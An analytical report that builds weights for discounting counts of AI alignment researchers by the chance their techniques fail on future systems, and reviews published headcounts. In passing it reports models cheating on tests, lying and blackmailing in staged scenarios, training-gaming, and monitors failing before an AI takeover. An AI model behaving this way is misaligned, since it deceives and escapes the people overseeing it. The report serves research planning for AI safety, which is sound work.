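# How to discount alignment headcount for work that may not carry over to future AI systems

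## Why a headcount of alignment researchers may need a discount

Estimates of how many people work on preventing an AI catastrophe are usually given as a headcount or as a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time workers count as one. Many of the people counted do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as humans intend, and some of them spend their time tuning models that companies already sell. Some experts doubt that this work will carry over to much more capable systems. If 100 researchers tune current models, counting all of them as working to prevent a catastrophe ignores this doubt, while counting none of them assumes that their methods will fail.

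A discount gives each researcher a weight between zero and one, reflecting the doubt about whether their work will carry over to future AI systems. The weights add up to an effective headcount. No published model appears to do exactly this, so the formulas that follow were made for this report, and their inputs are assumptions except where a named source supplies them.

### The terms

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls AI risks existential if they could lead to human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of human power. A catastrophic failure is an AI system causing such an outcome. The target system is the first AI system capable of causing one, whether or not it ever does.

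Today's models are some number of generations away from the target system. A generation is the step from one frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to its successor. These steps can be short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

Preference tuning means training a model on human or AI judgements of its outputs so that it behaves as people want. 80,000 Hours describes two common forms in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people evaluate a model's outputs and training rewards the model accordingly. In constitutional AI, developers give the model a written list of rules, have it find and revise any of its outputs that break the rules, and then train it further on the revised outputs.

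Reliability work reduces how often current models make mistakes, wrongly refuse requests or break in ordinary use. For example, an engineer who stops a coding assistant from losing track of a long task halfway through is doing reliability work. This is a convenient label rather than an established term, and it is hard to separate from preference tuning because one training run can serve both purposes.

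### The dispute over whether the work carries over

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, makes the most detailed case for optimism. As developers scaled up reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025, models began to cheat on tests, lie and, in staged scenarios, blackmail people. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that simple fixes dealt with much of this, and that a mix of supervised examples, training prompts and synthetic data reduced one class of misbehaviour to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He expects the path to more capable models to be continuous, so that safeguards can change along with the models. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. Others doubt that supervision will keep working. Preference tuning needs a judge who can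 tell good output from bad, and 80,000 Hours warns that it might break down once humans can no longer evaluate what the models produce. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that penalising bad behaviour could produce a model that still seeks reward and simply tries harder to escape the penalty.

Neither side has decisive evidence. Leike's main measure is an automated audit, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. He calls the measure very imperfect, and it covers only models whose outputs people can still read. He describes this as alignment "on easy mode" and accepts that many current approaches will not work the same way beyond that point. His results are therefore good evidence that work carries over from one generation to the next, but weak evidence about the target system.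 The sceptics' argument is plausible, but it concerns a system that nobody has built. When a reader asked one of them, plex, for evidence that current methods would fail to transfer, plex conceded that *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) had not explained why each method falls short. Given this evidence, it is more honest to weight a headcount by the probability that the work carries over than to count the work fully or not at all.

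### From the naive rule to the weight

The count uses a reference researcher as its unit. This person works full time on catastrophic failure, produces results that fully carry over to the target system, and counts as exactly 1. Doubt about whether other researchers' work will carry over is expressed as the non-transfer probability, p, which is the probability that a group's techniques stop working at or before the target system. Because p is cumulative, someone who thinks the techniques have a 10% chance of failing at each generation has a p much higher than 10% if several generations remain.

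When a reader asked Christiano what he meant by methods breaking down, he answered that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without also letting it take over. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that a takeover happens anyway because developers apply them badly. He also allows that the methods could break down and someone could find another approach in time. Because p concerns whether techniques stop working in this sense, a reader's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover can't be used in its place.

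The obvious way to use p is to subtract it:

w = 1 − p

Here w is the weight, or how much one member of the group counts for. With p = 0.25, which is within the range Christiano guesses for existing methods, each researcher counts for 0.75 and the 100 researchers count for 75. The weight is an expected value, since a researcher counts for 1 if the techniques hold and 0 if they fail.

That zero is hard to defend. 80,000 Hours argues that a thriving research community would leave the world better placed to handle the risks even if many of the approaches it had developed became obsolete. People who have tuned models for years know how to build training data, run evaluations and read transcripts for signs of trouble. They have working tools, and colleagues who trust their results. Some of that would be useful to whoever had to find a replacement method. The retained share, R, is the share of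 a group's value that survives if its techniques stop working, and it takes the place of the zero:

| Scenario | Probability | Value of one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques hold | 1 − p | 1 |
| Techniques fail | p | R |

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives

(1 − p) × 1 + p × R = 1 − p(1 − R)

The part subtracted from 1 is the depreciation discount, d, the share of value lost in expectation to non-transfer:

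d = p(1 − R)

The discount is p, as under the naive rule, if nothing survives (R = 0), and zero if everything survives (R = 1), however likely the failure is.

If p stays at 0.25 but R = 0.4, the discount for the same 100 researchers is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Each researcher then counts for 0.85, and the effective headcount is 85 instead of 75. This figure is the average of two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. There is a 75% chance that the group counts for 100 and a 25% chance that it counts for 40, which gives 75 + 10 = 85.

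The share of value that failed techniques retain, R, can matter as much as the probability of failure, p, that people argue about. An optimist who sets p = 0.15 and R = 0 gives researchers a weight of 0.85. A pessimist who sets p = 0.5 and R = 0.7 gives them the same weight, even though the two disagree sharply about whether present methods will hold.

Two more factors complete the weight. Aim, a, measures how much an hour of the group's work bears on catastrophic failure if its results carry over, relative to an hour of the reference researcher's. Gradual survival, h, is the share of value left after ordinary obsolescence over the generations in between, if no breakdown occurs. Both apply before anyone asks whether the techniques hold, so both multiply the whole expression:

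w = a × h × (1 − d)

The calculation for the 100 researchers set a and h to 1. If h were 0.8 instead, the weight would fall from 0.85 to 0.68 and the effective headcount to 68.

Because h is outside the bracket, a researcher in the failure scenario is worth a × h × R, so R has to be a share of the value that would have remained after ageing, not of the work's value today. Someone who thinks skills do not age and would keep 40% of today's value after a breakdown should therefore divide by h and enter R = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The weight is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.70, compared with 0.68 if they enter R = 0.4. This small gap widens as h falls.

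### Aim, ageing and breakdown

People who say that tuning current models "doesn't count" may mean that the work is aimed at something else, that it will become outdated, or that it will stop working. They often mean more than one of these.

Criticism of what alignment research aims at would apply even if every result carried over perfectly to future systems. plex contrasts "product alignment", getting AI systems to do roughly what their users ask, with the problem of building minds that stay safe when they become far more capable than people. plex argues that product alignment attracts more effort because it makes models more useful right away, its experiments give quick feedback, and companies and funders find it easier to hire for and evaluate. None of these reasons concerns whether the results transfer. A team that stops a shopping assistant from refusing harmless requests may produce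 a method that works forever but bears only slightly on catastrophic failure, so its work has a low a and a p that may be close to zero.

People disagree about how much of the field this complaint covers. Christiano sorts the large majority of current alignment research into shaping how models generalise from their training, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. One reader objected that most of what is called alignment research is building training environments vaguely associated with good behaviour. Christiano replied that he counts such adjustments among existing techniques, but his central example was the more deliberate work of changing parts of the training process that do not affect competitiveness and learning how this changes the way models generalise. If the reader is right about how researchers spend their time, the average a is lower than Christiano's categories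 suggest.

Alignment work can also lose value by ageing, without anything breaking. Leike describes how his colleagues found and removed a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 unusually good at noticing when it was being tested. That repair applies to one model's training, so it loses much of its value when a successor trained on different data replaces the model. The method of searching for such datasets lasts longer. Someone has to redo part of the work for each generation, and h measures how much of the original remains when the target system arrives.

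Unlike ageing, breakdown cannot be fixed with upkeep. Christiano describes how methods could reach a point where no amount of extra effort would make them work, for instance because very capable models converge on doing whatever the training process rewards, however developers set it up. The value of p should account for this possibility.

The three can produce the same weight for quite different reasons, as these assumed cases show:

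| Main weakness of the group's work | a | h | p | R | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed mostly at ordinary product quality | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | any | 0.6 |
| Ages as new models arrive | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | any | 0.6 |
| May stop working altogether | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Proof that the group's techniques will still work on the target system would raise only the bottom row, from 0.6 to 1. Moving the team to work on catastrophic failure would raise only the top row. If developers built more generations before the target system, the middle row would fall, and the bottom row could fall too, because p is cumulative and each extra generation may add its own risk of breakdown. Only the top row would be sure to stay at 0.6, because it assumes that nothing ages or breaks.

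Merging the complaints can also lead to double counting. Suppose a sceptic says that half of this work is irrelevant to superintelligence, and an estimator, unsure what that means, sets both a = 0.5 and p = 0.5, with R = 0. The weight is then 0.25, although the sceptic raised only one doubt, which justifies a weight of 0.5. The estimator can usually tell which factor the doubt belongs to by asking whether the work would matter if its results carried over in full.

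80,000 Hours notes that market incentives might already be enough to drive work such as RLHF forward, in which case its safety benefits would probably arrive eventually, whoever chose to work on it. The weight does not include this further objection, because it concerns what one more recruit would add. An effective headcount measures the work people are doing now, including work that others would have done in their place.

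### What the weight changes

Headcounts of this kind are mostly used to judge neglectedness, or how little effort a problem receives for its size. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated technical safety research separately from governance and strategy. He counted only time spent directly on existential risk, which gives direct work a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. A modest discount would not have changed his main conclusion. He had just raised his total by a third and judged that the change hardly mattered for decisions, because the field was highly neglected on either figure.

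The comparison between technical and governance work is more fragile, because the discount affects them unequally. 80,000 Hours argues that many governance and policy approaches could help whatever form advanced AI takes, which suggests a low p for them. If only technical researchers are discounted, technical alignment looks more neglected relative to governance than the raw numbers imply. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counts about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. If every non-technical FTE counts as 1, the technical group becomes the smaller one once its average weight drops below about 0.83. The two answers for the 100 researchers fall on either side of that threshold: applied to every technical FTE, a weight of 0.85 leaves 510, and the naive 0.75 leaves 450. Both figures exaggerate the effect, since many technical researchers do not tune models at all,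 and governance work can also become outdated. For example, a rule written around how companies train models today may not fit the target system.

If the discount is large, the shortage is in technical work whose results are more likely to carry over. A lower technical headcount is not a reason to hire more people to tune models, because each new hire would be discounted as much as the people already doing that work.

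## Choosing whom to count and the unit to count in

How much a discount changes a headcount depends on how many of the people counted tune models. Few do in McAleese's count, which is probably the most detailed public one. Other published figures range from a few dozen people to thousands of years of work, so the choice of count can matter more than the size of the discount.

### How McAleese counted

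McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, of which 67 were still active in September 2025, with 604 FTEs between them. He estimated each organisation's FTEs by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and research output, then making what he calls an intuitive guess. At the large AI companies, he included teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. That gave 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

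Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. One noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese removed the duplicate, and his corrected table lists Apart at 30. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. When someone else asked why the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so small, McAleese conceded that he might be underestimating both. He added that many staff might work on safety only some of the time, which could raise the effective total significantly.

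A reader raised a more general objection after comparing the new figures with McAleese's 2022 count. The new count has more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, where the old one had fewer than 50, and the other revisions also went up. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, today's total is probably 50% to 100% higher than his count, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 600. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to organisations he had added, which supports the reader's argument. He also attributed them to a new assumption that every organisation has always had its present size, which raises the figures for past years even if he had missed nobody. The suggested correction therefore rests partly on a change of method, and 1,200 looks like a generous upper estimate for the kind of organisation McAleese counts.

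The same assumption makes his growth rate less reliable than his total. McAleese estimates that technical FTEs grow by 21% a year. But his 2010 figure includes all 30 of Google DeepMind's present safety FTEs, because the company was founded that year, and growth inside existing organisations never shows up. Someone who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then did research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. Inflated early figures make growth look slower, so the true rate is probably above 21%. Nobody appears to have repeated the count in 2026. Extending it by one year at 21% gives a projection of about 730 technical FTEs for September 2026.

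McAleese also accepted a reader's point that he had counted the people working at AI safety organisations and used that number as a proxy for the size of the field. His example of someone the count misses was a person who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and splits their time between running benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. Many people who tune models for a living fit this description.

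### Where the people who tune models are

McAleese assigned each organisation a single research category. Adding up the active organisations in his table gives this breakdown:

| Category | FTEs | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of what models can and will do | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
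| All other categories | 110 | 18% |

None of these categories is preference tuning. The closest is the safety of large language models, and most of the FTEs in it belong to university groups and small nonprofits. The breakdown is coarse because a company with many teams still gets one category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams there, only one of which is the interpretability team.

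Arb Research sorted the field by type of work instead of by employer. One of its entries is "iterative alignment", which means nudging a model towards better behaviour by optimising its outputs, and preference tuning falls largely within it. At most AI companies, this work is done by the post-training teams, who train a model further after it has learned to predict a huge body of text. Arb puts these teams at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". The qualification is fair, since Arb spent only about two hours on each entry and relied on public information. But that can't explain the gap between Arb's estimate and McAleese's figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, which add up to 90 FTEs. Even if all 90 tuned models, his total would leave out more than 400 of Arb's 500.

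Applying a preference-tuning discount to his total therefore marks down people who mostly do something else. The calculation below illustrates how much this matters. It assumes that all 82 FTEs in the language-model category tune models, that nobody else on his list does, and that a broader count adds Arb's 500 with no overlap. The weights of 0.85 and 0.5 are also assumptions, and aim is set to 1 for everybody.

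| | McAleese's count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| FTEs before any discount | 604 | 1,104 |
| FTEs who tune models | 82 | 582 |
| Effective headcount if they count for 0.85 | 592 | 1,017 |
| Effective headcount if they count for 0.5 | 563 | 813 |
| Effective headcount if everyone counts for 0.85 | 513 | 938 |

Applying a weight of 0.85 only to people who tune models removes 12 people from McAleese's total, while applying it to everyone removes 91. Lowering the weight to 0.5 for those who tune models removes 7% of McAleese's narrow count and 26% of the broad count. Doubt about preference tuning therefore makes little difference for someone who starts from McAleese's 600. If they also doubt that interpretability or evaluations will carry over, they need a separate non-transfer probability for those groups.

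One problem with the broad count is that post-training staff spend much of their time on ordinary product quality. If their aim is 0.2, which is also an assumption, the 500 staff count as 100 researchers before the discount for transfer and 85 after it. Discounting for whether their techniques will last therefore removes 15 researchers, while discounting for aim removes 400.

Anyone building a broad count also has to decide which kinds of work to include. Arb Research gives 50 to 150 FTEs for synthetic data for alignment, 20 to 50 for improving the quality of human preference data, and more than 100 for safeguards such as classifiers that block harmful requests. Work on preference data clearly belongs with preference tuning. Safeguards sit outside the model and could fail for different reasons, so they are better counted separately. Adding Arb's entries would count some people several times.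 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, appears under at least five of the interpretability entries. Some of the ranges are also very wide, such as 5 to 50 FTEs for AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of models that may be trying to sabotage that work.

The number of safety staff counted at a single company can depend heavily on the definition used. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* relays figures from Olson's (2026) newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, of about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had found 15 six months earlier. OpenAI's safety staff is unlikely to have grown thirteenfold in that time, so most of the difference must come from who counts as safety staff. Mentat complains that the figures come without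 a definition. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 373 tune models, which makes the figure a poor base for a discount.

plex's guess goes to the other extreme. A footnote to *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* estimates that somewhere in the "mid tens" of people worldwide, so perhaps 40 to 60, focus on what look like the main cruxes of making superintelligence safe. plex excludes most theorists too, on the grounds that they study the basic science of machine learning instead of working backwards from what surviving superintelligence would require. The guess comes with no list of names, but its size is believable. McAleese's table has only 12 active FTEs in agent foundations and theoretical safety research, which are probably the nearest categories.

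The mid-tens figure counts only people plex picked out because their work addresses the target system, so it would make no sense to discount it again because RLHF may fail. The figure is also not an effective headcount. It would be one only if everyone else's work were worth nothing, and plex says that product alignment might help.

### People working now and years already worked

The March 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates the total work on AI safety and alignment since 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*. Its estimate ranges from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. It counts anyone who spends more than 25% of their time on safety, in proportion to that time, including academics, independent researchers and government staff.

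The range comes from Fermi estimates (rough calculations built from a chain of guesses) that the essay's author requested from versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Most started from McAleese's data, and they differed mainly in how far they scaled his numbers up to allow for omissions and for the wider definition. The author then took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, and included a small allowance for research into how language models learn. This is a reasonable way to avoid too narrow a range, but it adds no new evidence about how many people there were. Claude also estimated 5,000 to 7,500 person-years under McAleese's stricter criteria. Stricter criteria should give a smaller total, but oddly, the low end of this estimate is higher than the low end of the range for the wider definition.

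A simple calculation suggests that the low end is about right for McAleese's kind of researcher. If 600 people work in the field this year and the number has always grown by 21% a year, then last year there were 600/1.21, the year before 600/1.21², and so on. The whole series adds up to

600 × 1.21 / 0.21 ≈ 3,500 person-years

This figure covers only technical work, and it would be lower if growth had been faster than 21%. The total would reach 27,000 only if the people McAleese leaves out had done several times as much work as those he counts.

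Whether to count person-years or people depends on the question. To judge how hard alignment is, the essay compares the total effort so far, in person-years, with what it took to make steam engines safe (which it estimates at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years) and to land on the Moon (more than three million). Neglectedness depends instead on how many people are working now. A headcount is a rate, so 604 FTEs do 604 person-years of work in a year and would take between 16 and 17 years to do 10,000. Comparing 10,000 person-years for alignment with a headcount of 500 for governance would compare a quarter of a century of work with one year of it.

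Doubts about transfer apply to both quantities. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* observes that people who think alignment needs an entirely new paradigm tend to regard much of the work so far as wasted, or at best as preliminary exploration. The essay rejects this view and predicts that AI safety will resemble air safety, where engineers add one layer of precautions after another. The two views imply very different values of p for the same person-years. The accumulated total also needs a separate value of h for each year's work, because work from 2015 has already been through many more generations of models than work from 2025.

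### The quality-adjusted research year

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, has come closest to a common unit for different kinds of research. To compare programmes that bring people into the field, such as student groups, prizes and conference workshops, it commissioned cost-effectiveness models that express their benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models withstand inputs designed to make them fail.

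Other work counts for more or less than this unit according to three weights. Scientist-equivalence adjusts for the type of researcher. In its models of programmes for professionals, CAIS set this weight at 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. Ability adjusts for how good the person is compared with the average. Relevance adjusts for the topic. CAIS gave 10 to research on trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, and 100 to research on making models averse to gaining power. Each weight is a rate of exchange, so a relevance of 10 means CAIS would give up ten hours of robustness research for one hour of otherwise similar research on trojans.

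For one participant in a programme, the model multiplies these weights together and adds up the result over a career of up to 60 years:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

A programme's benefit is the difference it makes to this total. In the simplest example CAIS gives, a programme raises the relevance of 100 people's work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years. This yields 0.6 QARYs per person, or 60 altogether. A headcount would have counted either 100 new safety researchers or none.

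The relevance weight is close to what aim measures, but the two use different units. CAIS's unit is a middling topic, so its weights can go far above 1, while the reference researcher's aim is exactly 1. An estimator can convert a relevance weight to an aim by dividing it by the weight of the reference researcher's topic. If that topic is power aversion, rated 100, trojans get an aim of 0.1 and robustness 0.01. If it is trojans, robustness gets 0.1. A hundred robustness researchers therefore count as 1 reference researcher in the first case and 10 in the second. The ratio between two groups is the same whichever reference the estimator picks, which is a good reason to trust comparisons between groups more than the total.

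CAIS says the numbers are its own opinions. When a reader asked how the model for professional programmes had arrived at some of its estimates, CAIS answered that it had relied on the beliefs of people who run such programmes, and that it was offering a framework, not confident conclusions. The reader replied that it was still unclear where those people's numbers came from. The unit also doesn't cover governance, since the model gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. The model has no separate factor for the chance that results fail to carry over. CAIS addresses this only in a footnote, where it says it expects current work on honesty and dangerous capabilities to apply to later language models to a significant extent. A relevance weight may therefore already include some doubt about transfer, and anyone who uses it as an aim and also applies p could be counting that doubt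 twice.

The model's time discount reflects the advantage of doing research early, not how quickly the results become obsolete, though the two are easy to confuse. CAIS values a year of research that starts next year at 20% less than one that starts today, so six years of research starting eight years from now are worth about one year starting today. It argues that new research topics tend to grow exponentially, which gives the few people who start early an outsized influence on everyone who follows. For example, CAIS guesses that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model, might have 20% more researchers today if it had begun a year sooner.

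Unlike CAIS's discount rate, obsolescence favors later research. Suppose the target system arrives in four years and results lose 20% of their value each year until then. Research done today keeps 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its value, while research done three years from now ages for only one year and keeps 80%. CAIS's rate would instead value the later research at 0.8³, or 51%, of today's. Using CAIS's 20% to set h would therefore treat a reason to act early as a reason to wait. CAIS acknowledges that some people prefer to wait because they think the most useful safety work will need more advanced models, and they can enter a negative rate in CAIS's model.

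### Setting aim by trading hours

CAIS defines a weight as an exchange of hours, which works well for aim. The estimator describes the reference researcher's work and the group's work, then asks someone who knows both: "How many typical hours of this group's work would you give up for one typical hour of the reference researcher's, if the people were equally skilled and all their results were certain to carry over?" The aim is 1 divided by the answer. For example, if the group does preference tuning and the answer is five hours, a = 0.2.

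Each condition in the question excludes a different factor from the answer. Certainty that the results carry over excludes p and h, which enter the weight separately. Equal skill excludes seniority, which can outweigh everything else. On CAIS's weights, a professor's hour is worth a hundred of a PhD student's. Anyone can adjust for seniority if they do it for every group, but adjusting only one would make it look better or worse than the rest. The question asks about typical hours because an extra hour is often worth less than the average one. If a company already has 200 people tuning its models, one more may add very little, but the headcount includes the work of all 200.

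It also helps to describe real tasks, because people asked about "alignment research" may rate the label rather than the work. They could, for example, compare an hour spent stopping a chatbot from flattering its users with an hour spent testing whether a model will sabotage its own safety checks. The best reference is work that the estimator thinks bears on catastrophic failure as directly as any, since otherwise some groups will have an aim above 1.

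People will give different answers, and the result depends on whether their answers are converted to aims before or after averaging. Suppose one adviser would trade 2 hours of preference tuning for an hour of the reference researcher's work and another would trade 10. Their aims are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. Averaging the hours first gives 6, which is an aim of 0.17. Since the effective headcount adds up aims, an estimator who thinks the two advisers are equally likely to be right should use 0.3. With 500 FTEs, the two methods give 150 and 83 researchers before any discount, so it is worth showing the separate answers alongside the average.

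Adding a third group provides a quick check on whether an adviser's answers are consistent. If an adviser values an hour of preference tuning at half an hour of safeguards work, and an hour of safeguards work at 0.6 of the reference researcher's hour, preference tuning should have an aim of 0.3. An adviser who said 0.1 when asked directly has to change one of the three answers. People are often much surer how neighbouring kinds of work compare with each other than how either compares with an abstract reference, so it can be easier to build the scale from comparisons between neighbours.

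### Mixed roles

Many researchers do several kinds of work in a week. The simplest solution is to divide their time before applying any weights. Take an engineer who spends 40% of her time on AI control and 60% on preference tuning. She enters the count as 0.4 FTE in one group and 0.6 FTE in the other. If control work has a weight of 0.95 and preference tuning a weight of 0.17 (an aim of 0.2 and a discount of 0.15, with h at 1), she counts for

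0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.48

Averaging her aim and her discount separately and then multiplying the averages would give 0.46. This method applies part of the larger discount for preference tuning to her hours on control, which contribute most of her value. The difference in the result is small here but grows as the discounts become more unequal.

A more serious mistake is to discount the same person twice. If only 40% of someone's work concerns catastrophic failure, an estimator may record 0.4 FTE and then enter 0.4 again for aim, so the person counts as only 0.16 FTE. Once the headcount excludes the irrelevant hours, aim should describe only the hours that remain.

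Published counts often already discount part-time work, which affects how much further a later weight should reduce them. McAleese counted full-time teams at the large companies, so part-time contributors there are mostly absent. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* counts people in proportion to their time but leaves out anyone at or below 25%. That threshold may exclude a great deal of post-training work. For example, it would leave out 400 engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety, though together they do as much safety work as 80 full-time researchers. Counts of governance staff, by contrast, can include too much work on other topics. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs he had listed there worked on the governance of transformative AI, and McAleese replied that he could lower the figure.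 Discounting engineers for mixed work while counting all 25 FTEs in full would overstate governance work relative to technical work, even before any discount for work that may not transfer.

Some hours can't be divided between safety and other work, because a single training run can make a model both more pleasant to use and less likely to deceive the people overseeing it. An engineer's whole day on such a run belongs in the preference-tuning group, and its value has to come from the trade of hours. That value may be higher than the time she spends thinking about safety would suggest.

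## Estimating the probability that techniques will not carry over

Much of the disagreement about the non-transfer probability, p, comes from people answering different questions. Suppose an estimator asks three advisers how likely it is that RLHF "won't scale". One takes this to mean that future models will need new training data, and says 95%. Another takes it to mean that RLHF won't be enough on its own to make a superhuman system safe, and says 80%. The last takes it to mean that RLHF will stop helping at all, and says 30%. The three could give these answers and still agree about what will happen. Averaging their answers gives 68%, which doesn't estimate p under any of the three interpretations.

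The weight should be based on the last adviser's reading. Replacing old data is upkeep, so a worry about data belongs in gradual survival, h. The worry that RLHF won't be enough on its own is fair, but it doesn't justify counting RLHF work as zero, just as nobody would count brake engineers as zero because brakes alone don't make a car safe.

### Wording the event

A usable statement says which techniques it covers, which system they have to work on and what would count as failure. For preference tuning, it could read:

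> By the time a developer builds the first AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, training models on judgements of their outputs will no longer make the most capable models safer to use for competitive work, even if developers keep the data and settings up to date.

The words "competitive work" matter because companies would be under pressure to drop a method that made a model safe by making it far less useful than its rivals. Such a method therefore counts as a failure. The last clause excludes ordinary ageing from p. Since p is cumulative, an estimator has to convert it before using it as a rate per generation.

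The estimator also has to decide how much a technique can change and still count as the same technique. For example, developers already use AI judges alongside human ones in preference tuning. If they later give those judges new ways to check each other's work, one person will say that preference tuning survived with upkeep, and another will say that a new method replaced it. Either definition works if the estimator uses it for both p and h. A wider definition lowers p, but it also lowers h, because developers will have replaced more of the original work.

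### Christiano's estimate

The best public example of a stated event comes from Christiano, who guesses in *Returning to ARC* at a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI. He clarified what counts as a breakdown only after a reader objected that developers are already failing to align current models and asked how methods that don't work today could scale to superintelligence. Christiano replied with the takeover test described earlier, under which a model that cheats on its coding tasks is misaligned, but the methods still hold as long as people can get competitive work out of it without a takeover. He added that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now, which would make a takeover significantly less likely.

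He warns that many methods could fail for the same reason. He thinks attempts to shape how models generalise are promising but highly correlated. None of them would work if very capable models always ended up "training-gaming", which means pursuing whatever behaviour training is most likely to reward.

Research on preventing malicious behaviour, for example by monitoring what models do, has a different shared weakness. Christiano says that even optimists expect it to break down at some point, when people who rely on untrustworthy AI advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, but he expects many methods to fail together. Better detection of misalignment doesn't solve the problem, because a developer who finds a misaligned model still has to fix it, and the available fixes are the same methods that may have stopped working.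 The developer could also slow down, but Christiano expects long delays to be difficult and quite possibly to fail.

The largest exception he names is ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which aims to understand models well enough for developers to train against what they find. He thinks it should be judged like ARC's own research, as an attempt to build something new in case existing methods fail.

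The same reader also objected that most alignment research falls outside Christiano's categories. The reader asked where he would put writing Anthropic's constitution and building training around it, or developing RLHF pipelines, and argued that there is vastly more of this work than of the research Christiano had listed. The reader called the research in all three categories immature, and noted that the latest cybersecurity incidents seemed to have occurred at similar rates in all developers' models, despite large differences in how much each developer invests in alignment. Christiano replied that his "existing techniques" include training on documents about intended behaviour, having a model monitor traffic, and adjusting training environments. He thought these changes were more likely to help than the reader did, but didn't want to argue about it there. The reader accepted that almost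 all alignment research would count as shaping generalisation on such a broad definition, and said the case for it scaling to superintelligence was very weak, though such scaling was not impossible.

This exchange shows that two people can accept the same list of techniques and still need very different values of p for preference tuning. Christiano's 20–30% is a guess about all of the field's techniques. Preference tuning is only one part of that, though most people in a broad headcount work on it.

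### From all existing methods to preference tuning

Preference tuning's own chance of failing is probably higher than 25%, so copying that figure into its weight would be a mistake. Christiano's event happens only if no existing method can keep a system under control, but preference tuning could stop helping while another method still works.

The chance that one method fails can be higher than the chance that they all fail, and the gap depends on how often they fail together. A simple illustration treats shaping generalisation and preventing malicious behaviour as two defences, either of which would be enough. It assumes that they are equally likely to fail and that there is a 25% chance that both fail. If they always fail together, each has a 25% chance of failing. If they fail independently, each has a 50% chance, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Preference tuning belongs with the first defence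 and shares its vulnerability to training-gaming, so its p is between 0.25 and 0.5.

Christiano says that methods within each group are highly correlated, but he says less about whether one group's failure would make the other likely to fail. There is some reason to expect this, since a model that games its training would also have an incentive to behave well when monitored. An estimator who thinks the link is moderately strong might choose 0.4. Someone who thinks preference tuning is more fragile than the other methods would choose a higher value, because the calculation assumes all the methods are equally fragile.

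Christiano's event also differs from p in its deadline, which is broadly superhuman AI. The target system may come several generations earlier, and this lowers the estimate. If a quarter of the failures would happen only after the target system, the estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.3. This is close to Christiano's figure, but only because the assumed corrections nearly cancel. If the defences failed independently and always by the time of the target system, p would be 0.5. If they always failed together and half of the failures came after the target system, p would be about 0.13.

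If the estimate stops at the target system, a technique that works on the first dangerous system but fails on the next one counts as a success, even though the next one could cause the catastrophe. An estimator who finds this unacceptable can make broadly superhuman AI the target instead and keep p at 0.4, but h must then also cover the extra generations.

### Reasons for a higher p

The most obvious weakness of preference tuning is that it relies on people to judge behaviour. Once they can't tell good behaviour from bad, training rewards whatever looks good to them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, told Transformer that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans, which nobody has had to do yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are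 qualitatively very superhuman.

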